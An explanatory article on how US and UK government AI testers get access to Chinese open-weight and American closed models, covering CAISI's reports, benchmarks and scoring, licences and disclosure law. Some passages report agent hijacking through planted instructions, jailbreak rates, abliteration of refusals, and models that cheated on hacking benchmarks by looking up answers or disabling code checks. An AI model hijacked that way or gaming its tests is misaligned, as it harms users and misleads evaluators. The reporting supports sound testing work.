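# Why government AI testers say more about Chinese open-weight models than about American closed ones

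## How do government testers get hold of an AI model?

Government AI testers examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for gaps in the protections that developers put around those abilities. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a public body that does this testing, and both have published detailed reports on named Chinese models. Most of those models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download and run them. The two bodies have published much less about American closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, although their testers often see these models before the public does.

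Government testers may say more about Chinese open-weight models than American closed ones partly because of how they get access to them. Anyone can download an open-weight model from a public website, but a closed model runs on the company's own servers, and testers can use it only as long as the company agrees.

### The two institutes

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026 it took its current name, which is also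 the title of its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI is the name on the body's reports about Chinese models and the most convenient one to use for all three periods.

On that page NIST directs CAISI to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to work through voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI must also assess "adversary" systems for backdoors and malign foreign influence, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. It does not license models. Nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to heed it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*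 points out, and it runs on $10 million a year.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Since 2023, according to its own *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it has measured how well models carry out cyberattacks. It also looks for weaknesses in developers' safeguards. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, so companies don't need its approval to launch a model, but Transformer says it has more influence within the British government than CAISI has within the American one. ABC News puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer puts it at almost six times and says UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

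With no power to demand a model, both bodies have to download it, use it as a customer would, or borrow it.

### Downloading the weights

An appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI's staff obtained and ran the model, which was made by the Beijing company Z.ai. They downloaded its weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They did the same with models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. They sent no queries to either company's service or to other firms that host these models for customers.

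A tester who downloads a model's weights can measure almost anything about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. Downloading the weights gives a tester white-box access from the first day. The tester can even edit the refusals out of the weights, a technique called abliteration. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily somebody could misuse the model.

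Testers who download a model have to run it properly without help. The files of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, come to 1.56 terabytes, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, and few people own the hardware for that. CAISI had to decide at what numerical precision to run GLM-5.2, and chose the compressed 8-bit version because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version to its users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to rule out a faulty set-up. UK AISI acknowledges that its set-up probably understates the abilities of open-weight models slightly, because it did no special tuning. CAISI also warns that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards, so its findings describe the model that people can host themselves and may not describe the product that Z.ai sells.

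The developer sees none of the prompts and cannot interrupt the tests or take the model back. UK AISI treats the permanence of releasing weights mainly as a danger, because the developer can never regain the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. But that permanence also protects a tester, because the copy on its servers will run next year exactly as it does today, even if its last report angered the company.

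### What an open licence permits

A developer that releases a model's weights under an open licence consents in advance to anyone testing the model, so it is slightly inaccurate to say, as people sometimes do, that such a test takes place without the developer's consent. But testers don't ask permission to run a particular test, so the developer has no chance to refuse, set conditions or ask to see a draft of the report.

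The scope of that general permission depends on the license's wording. DeepSeek put its V4 models under the MIT License, a short and very permissive license long used for open-source software. It previewed the models on April 24, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), for the earlier Kimi K2 line, reproduces the MIT wording, which allows anyone, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, publish, distribute or sell the software, provided that copies carry the copyright notice. Moonshot added the condition that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2". CAISI tested one model in this line, Kimi K2 Thinking, in the month of its release.

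The licence for Kimi K3 is stricter, but it has no rule aimed at testers. Moonshot AI again grants permission to "any person", though it requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to language models and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. The licence keeps the display rule for very large products and requires users to obey applicable law. It exempts internal use from the hosting and display rules, as long as the software, its outputs and its capabilities are kept from third parties. A tester that printed the model's answers in a public report might arguably fall outside that exemption, but this would hardly matter because those rules apply to commercial hosting and commercial products, which a government laboratory doesn't sell.

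None of these licences bars a licensee from testing the model or publishing the results, or requires the licensee to tell the developer about either. The terms of some databases, by contrast, forbid customers to publish benchmark results. The Kimi licences also have no clause that lets Moonshot revoke the permission at will.

### Using the public service

Testers can't download a closed model, but once the company has released it, they can access it through an API, as other customers do. An API lets outside programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. CAISI used cloud-based API services to access the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its GLM-5.2 report.

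The public version of a model is the right one to test for some questions. A tester who wants to know how readily a product helps a criminal should test it with the protections a criminal would meet, and CAISI ran its safeguard comparisons on American models in the configuration open to the general public. But the public version is poorly suited to measuring what a model is capable of, because filters can hide some of its abilities. A model that refuses a task may get the same score as one that cannot do it. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically sound result. Testing the public version also means that any danger is found only after the public already has access to the model.

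A customer needs no special permission to start testing a closed model, but every prompt runs on machines that the company or its cloud partner controls. UK AISI lists monitoring, automatic classifiers and the power to ban users among the advantages of closed deployment. These tools exist to catch abuse, and a tester who repeatedly asks for working exploits looks much like an abuser. The company can close the tester's account. It can also change or retire the model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

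### Borrowing from the developer

The remaining way to get a model is through the developer's own staff. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It said developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

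Unfiltered access is separate from early access, and a tester may need it even for a model that is already on sale. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the Chinese model freely. To compare that model's full ability with that of American ones, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled. These safeguards are the filters and classifiers that surround a model. CAISI left active the refusals that training builds into the model itself. Since the filters run on the provider's side, CAISI could hardly have switched them off without the provider's help.

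Borrowing a model gives testers the best view of what the newest systems can do, at a time when a bad result may still change the product. But testers often can't examine a borrowed model as deeply as one they download. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, give them limited technical information and allow them only days when weeks would be better. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

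The developer has the most control here. It decides whether the test happens, which version the tester receives and when access ends, and it knows who is testing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies offer more access and protect themselves with non-disclosure agreements, logs of what evaluators do, and accounts that expire automatically. These are sensible precautions against leaks, and they also show how much of the process a developer can watch. The developer may see less of some testing, because the May 2026 agreements support work in classified environments. Under a voluntary agreement, the tester has no obvious remedy if the developer ends the arrangement or declines to renew it for the next model. The terms of the agreement determine what the tester may publish.

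### Three distinctions that run together

The terms "Chinese open models" and "American closed models" combine three distinctions. Whether a model is open or closed depends on who holds its weights. A model is released if the public can use it in any form, and domestic or foreign according to where its developer is based. The developer's location doesn't determine the other two, since both American and Chinese companies can publish their weights or keep them private.

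For about eleven days in July 2026, Kimi K3 was a foreign model that had been released but was still closed. Moonshot released it on July 16 on its own platform alone and promised the weights by July 27. UK AISI had announced that it would test K3 once the weights were public, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, before Moonshot had published them. The two institutes do not explain how they got access to the model. They write only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a selection of their tests, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot published the weights afterwards.

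Such cases are valuable because they are uncommon. GLM-5.2 was Chinese, open and already released when CAISI tested it. The models that CAISI tests under its agreements before launch are American, closed and unreleased. Because they differ from GLM-5.2 in all three ways, a reader cannot tell from comparing publications about them alone which difference affected how much the tester said.

### Candour, and two explanations for it

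The comparison also needs a measure. Candour here means how far a tester, in its own publication, does four things.

1. It names the model and the version, so that readers know which product the findings concern.
2. It gives figures, preferably with margins of error, where a vaguer report would have only "strong" or "limited".
3. It states adverse findings, such as a safeguard that failed.
4. It describes its method: which version it ran, on which tasks, with what budget and with which safeguards active.

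The words "in its own publication" matter because OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves listed vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, in documents that accompany their models, and the companies chose what to print there. The third mark needs some care too, because when a report contains no bad news, an outsider often cannot tell whether the tester held back or the model did well.

According to the access explanation, testers write freely about models they can get without asking, and more carefully about models a company lends them, because the company might not lend to them again. If this is right, testers should be just as guarded about a Chinese model they had borrowed, and just as frank about an American one they had downloaded.

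The mandate explanation is that testers are more open about some models than others because of what governments want said about foreign and domestic firms, regardless of how the testers got the models. Its supporters can cite CAISI's official duties towards "adversary" systems and American technology. They can also cite Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reports that administration officials told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments.

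## What has the US government published about Chinese open-weight models?

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate these models and publish the results. The first evaluation covered three DeepSeek models. Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 each got a separate report, and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. The reports on DeepSeek and on Kimi K2 Thinking show how CAISI writes when it needs nothing from the developer.

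### The first DeepSeek report

CAISI published its first evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four, only gpt-oss is open-weight. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with academic institutions and federal agencies.

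The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI's later report on Kimi K2 Thinking gave individual scores. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40%. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, by 54.8% to 42.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in public code.

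DeepSeek did worse on security. CAISI simulated agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions, and some of them sent phishing emails or ran malware. This ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, but *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports one of the underlying rates. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

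CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. On censorship, NIST reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were still fairly low. Ticong writes that on one dataset, V3.1 went along with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models.

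NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. NIST based this claim on a single American model, which did about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less. NIST's summary does not name the model, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

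The open-source developer Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He objected to its private benchmarks and asked why CAISI had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have shown that open models in general have weaker safeguards. He overstates the omission, since CAISI did include gpt-oss, which is also an open model. But NIST's summary gives a single jailbreaking figure for all the American reference models, so readers cannot tell how gpt-oss did, and Hartford says it is very easy to jailbreak. He also notes that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's weights. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* also pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newer V3.2.

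### Whose machines?

Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through their makers' services. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed. CAISI may have used its own machines or a cloud provider's, but in either case DeepSeek took no part in running the tests.

The choice of host can change the results. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China with those of a set of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed clearly from the other models' answers, but those from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. A censorship score for "R1" may therefore apply to only one way of serving the model, so testers should report where the model ran.

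### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on December 12. CAISI judged the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time of release, but still behind the leading American models on agent tasks in cybersecurity and software. CAISI does not say whose machines it used, but it refers readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods, so it probably ran the weights itself, as it did with DeepSeek.

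CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics, but its own scores are more mixed. In tests of hacking ability, Kimi K2 Thinking tied with V3.1 at 40% on Cybench but scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7% on CVE-Bench. It also beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI printed these scores without margins of error, which makes small differences hard to interpret. The other mathematics test, OTIS-AIME, has only 30 problems, so Kimi K2 Thinking's lead of nearly seven points over V3.1 amounts to about two problems.

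To test for censorship, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and measured the share of Communist Party talking points that each model's answers agreed with. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the share was about 26% in Chinese, close to the figure for R1-0528, but 7% in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warned against comparing these scores with those in the DeepSeek report because it had since expanded the set of questions.

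CAISI also counted downloads from Hugging Face. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, a week after DeepSeek previewed the model. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). CAISI ran it on rented H200 and B200 graphics chips in the cloud and followed DeepSeek's recommended settings, including how much text the model can handle and how much it may reason before answering.

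CAISI checked its set-up for V4 Pro by reproducing the developer's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It then compared V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, it again checked its set-up by reproducing a score that the model's developer had published.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
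|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
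| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All fields | Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI contrasted this with DeepSeek's own benchmark results, which put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. But as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out, DeepSeek concedes in its technical paper that the model trails the frontier by about three to six months. That estimate is only a few months from CAISI's.

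### How the overall score works

CAISI calculates the overall score with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. Raw marks are hard to compare when students take different exams, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats the AI models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. For its report on V4 Pro, it applied the method to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

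In the version CAISI chose, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI writes this chance as p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is capability, δ is difficulty and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

The scores are easier to interpret as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the scale of the overall score, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as CAISI explains in its GLM-5.2 report. (In the V4 Pro report it gives the same scale as a factor of three for every 200 points, which is a rounding of 3.16.) So a model's odds on a task are:

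odds = 10^((capability − difficulty) / 400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points. Dividing GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task by V4 Pro's cancels out the task's difficulty and leaves 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's on any task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1 and it solves the task about 93% of the time.

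The same ratio can mean a large or small difference in success rate, depending on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 90% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 99%, a difference few users would notice. If V4 Pro solves a hard task 10% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 about 61%.

The ratio of 14 also doesn't apply to whole benchmarks. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro scored 32%, a difference in odds of only about a factor of five. A benchmark includes some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail, which brings their average scores closer together. The formula also uses one number to describe a model's ability in every field. This fits V4 Pro poorly because it matches GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but scores less than half as much in cybersecurity.

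To convert points to months, CAISI finds when the American frontier was at V4 Pro's current level. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that pace, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points equals about two weeks. But this margin covers only the uncertainty in fitting these benchmarks. Choosing different benchmarks could shift the estimate by much more.

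### Which benchmarks make the gap

Brand and Lambert, who write the newsletter Interconnects, trace V4 Pro's low overall score to CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's scores support this explanation, with V4 Pro trailing GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on each of those benchmarks and by no more than seven on any of the other six. CAISI also weights each field equally, which lowers V4 Pro's overall score further because the three mathematics tests, where it does best, together count no more than cybersecurity.

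Brand and Lambert criticize each of the benchmarks behind the gap. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, and estimated the rest of the score statistically. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is CAISI's own benchmark and is not public. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, CAISI averaged scores differently from the official leaderboard.

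To address the suspicion that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad, CAISI says it committed to the overall suite beforehand and did not choose benchmarks by their results. It gives no date or public record of that commitment, so readers cannot verify it. Even a suite fixed in advance may suit some models better than others.

CAISI uses private tests to avoid contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. A model trained on the answers scores higher without being more capable. PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks guard against this, and V4 Pro does much worse on them than on most public tests. Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro falls furthest behind on CTF-Archive, which CAISI lists as a public benchmark in its GLM-5.2 report. The public mathematics tests may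 also be too easy to separate the models, since even GPT-5.4 mini scores 90% or more on all of them.

Other measurements put the Chinese models closer to the American ones. Brand and Lambert cite an index from the research group Epoch AI that also uses item response theory and has shown a gap of roughly three to seven months since R1. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares that chart with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed about the same.

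These charts may contradict each other less than they appear to. If American models are improving faster and faster, Chinese models can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in points grows. In its next measurement, in July 2026, CAISI found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level in cybersecurity with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. A lag of four to eight months, depending on the model and the field, would fit CAISI's results better than a single figure of eight.

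### The price of V4 Pro

By 2026 the cost comparison had turned in DeepSeek's favour. CAISI listed among its key findings that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Once again the comparison included only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI explained that it had excluded the others because they did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a token is a word or part of a word). Any such filter limits what the result can show, but this one left DeepSeek's cheapest serious American competitor, so it probably made V4 Pro's cost advantage look smaller than it would against the more expensive models that many businesses use.

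The cost comparison has other limits. CAISI left out PortBench because its method could not yet handle that benchmark's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. It counted only tasks that both models solved, so its figures exclude money spent on failed attempts. It also used the developers' list prices, although it had run V4 Pro on rented chips, so the result applies to customers of DeepSeek's service. A company that hosts the model itself will have different costs.

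### Testing without the developer's help

A tester that works alone can get a poor score out of a good model without realising it. The GPQA-Diamond check can catch some errors, such as damage from running the model at the wrong numerical precision. It is less useful for finding faults in how a model uses tools, because multiple-choice questions don't require them. Two of the benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, involve tools. However, V4 Pro scored a respectable 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which also tests agents, so a serious fault of that kind is unlikely.

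Smaller losses are harder to catch. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that told the model how to lay out its answer. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI had the prompt because Z.ai published it on the model's download page. If a developer doesn't publish a useful trick, an outside tester may never find it.

Brand and Lambert argue that CAISI's tests understate what models in general can do. CAISI runs its agents in a simple loop with a fixed budget, while developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools such as Claude Code. Brand thinks this makes the best open models look further behind the closed ones than they are, while Lambert thinks it makes them look closer.

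CAISI defends its method on the grounds that it treats every model alike. It gave each model the same basic agent, which comes with the testing software Inspect, and the same token limits. On PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, each attempt was limited to one million weighted tokens, which count the text a model writes at full weight and the text it reads at much less. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token limits. A uniform set-up is fair for ranking models, but it shows less reliably what a determined user could get any of them to do.

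Models can also score too high by cheating. CAISI searched its logs and found models looking up answers online or disabling the checks on their code. Such cases were rare on Cybench, making up at least 0.3% of the logs with successful solutions. CAISI identified three cases by GPT-5, one by OpenAI's o3, and none by the two DeepSeek models it checked, so this kind of cheating did not raise DeepSeek's Cybench scores.

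Self-hosting creates a different problem for tests of safeguards. In the GLM-5.2 report, the American models had their filters on, while the Chinese models had only their refusal training. Part of the difference in results may come from the filters, so the comparison is a poor guide to whether Chinese developers train their models to refuse less.

The advantage of working alone is that anyone with enough computing power can check the results by downloading V4 Pro, copying CAISI's settings and running the public benchmarks. By CAISI's later descriptions, seven of the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro report are public, but the other two, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, are among those that contribute most to the gap. CAISI has promised a fuller description of PortBench.

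Self-hosting also stops DeepSeek from training a later model on CAISI's private tasks, because DeepSeek never sees the prompts. But when CAISI sends a PortBench task to a closed model, the task passes through a provider's computers.

### How candid are these reports?

CAISI identifies what it tested very precisely. It distinguishes R1 from R1-0528, and its V4 Pro report states how much reasoning effort each model could use. Its reporting of margins of error has improved over time. It gave none for the Kimi K2 Thinking scores, but the V4 Pro report included them for the overall score, and the GLM-5.2 report included them for nearly every benchmark.

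CAISI published many adverse findings, but also results that help the Chinese companies. Besides V4 Pro's prices, it reported that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. The same tables include poor results for American models, such as gpt-oss's low score on SWE-Bench Verified.

CAISI describes its methods in enough detail for critics to challenge its results. Brand and Lambert's objections to the benchmarks behind V4 Pro's low score all concern facts that CAISI disclosed, two of them in notes to its table of results. Most of the reasons for thinking the eight-month figure is too high are in the report. The main omissions are the contents of the private benchmarks and details of the hosting for Kimi K2 Thinking.

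CAISI published results on censorship for the first DeepSeek models and for Kimi K2 Thinking, but none in its later reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The newer models' weights were just as easy to download as those of the earlier models, so lack of access cannot explain the omission. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick in a letter on August 13 whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for censorship.

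## What do the agreements with American developers let testers say?

When CAISI wrote about DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it had to observe only the terms of an open licence. It tests unreleased American models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the text of these agreements, so outsiders cannot know whether the agreements restrict what CAISI publishes. Federal law imposes some restrictions regardless, and it protects what a company tells a tester much more firmly than what the tester finds out for itself.

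### What NIST has disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes each one as a memorandum of understanding, a document that records what two parties intend to do. Such documents often create no enforceable duties, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, calls these two non-binding. NIST's announcement doesn't address whether they are binding, and a court would consider their wording as well as their title.

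The parties later renegotiated both memoranda. NIST disclosed this on May 5, 2026, when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the changes reflected Lutnick's directives to CAISI and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the older partnerships "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs". Neither account specifies which terms changed, so it is unclear whether CAISI's freedom to publish has grown, shrunk or stayed the same since 2024.

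NIST's two announcements disclose the following:

| Subject | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Memorandum of understanding | Not named for the three new deals |
| Access before release | Yes, to "major new models" | Yes |
| Access after release | Yes | Yes |
| Versions with safeguards reduced or off | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply them |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
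| Feedback to developers | Suggestions for safety improvements, with the UK institute | Information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" |
| Duration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| How either side can leave | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Publishing test results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* relays a report that the new deals call for the companies to supply models with reduced or disabled safeguards. If the report is right, this is a term of the agreements. NIST says only that developers "frequently" do it, which leaves open whether they have to.

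Classified testing may be the item in the table that most limits what CAISI can publish. Once officials classify a result, CAISI can't publish it even if the company has no objection. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from different agencies, so a finding can be shared widely inside the government without reaching the public. NIST also says the agreements have the "flexibility" to respond to advances in AI, but doesn't explain whether this means short terms, easy amendment or something else.

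The developers have made some findings public. In September 2025, CAISI referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic describing security improvements that resulted from CAISI's testing. The memoranda might have allowed only the companies to announce these improvements, or CAISI might have preferred to let them do it.

Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation. In his August letter, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal.

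### Memorandum or research contract?

The legal form matters because federal law has a special secrecy rule for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money. NIST has used CRADAs before, with the companies and universities that joined its AI Safety Institute Consortium.

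The secrecy rule, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner. It also lets the laboratory withhold the results of the joint research for up to five years, if those results would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner. These results would include a tester's own measurements, so if CAISI tested a model under a CRADA and found a serious weakness, its parent agency could lawfully keep the result from the public for five years, even if someone formally requested it.

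The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are probably not CRADAs, since NIST called the original documents memoranda and the spokesperson used the same term for the updated ones. This isn't conclusive. The statute defines a CRADA as "any agreement" under which a federal laboratory provides resources for specified research, so a lawyer might argue that a memorandum is a CRADA in substance. Either company could also have signed a separate CRADA alongside its memorandum. The public evidence doesn't show what form the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take, so the secrecy rule may or may not apply to them.

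### What Exemption 4 covers

The general rules apply to all five companies. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 protects businesses. It covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential", where "person" includes companies.

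In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is strictly necessary. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because the shops had not shown that publication would cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and reversed the decision.

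A developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model can easily meet this standard. It keeps the model secret from competitors, and it can ask CAISI for a promise of confidentiality before handing anything over. An agency can't avoid its FOIA duties by agreement, but such a promise in one of the unpublished agreements could help bring the company's material within the exemption.

Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency that withholds information must still show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosing it. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York interpreted this, for Exemption 4, as harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. An agency would have little trouble showing such harm for technical details of an unreleased flagship model.

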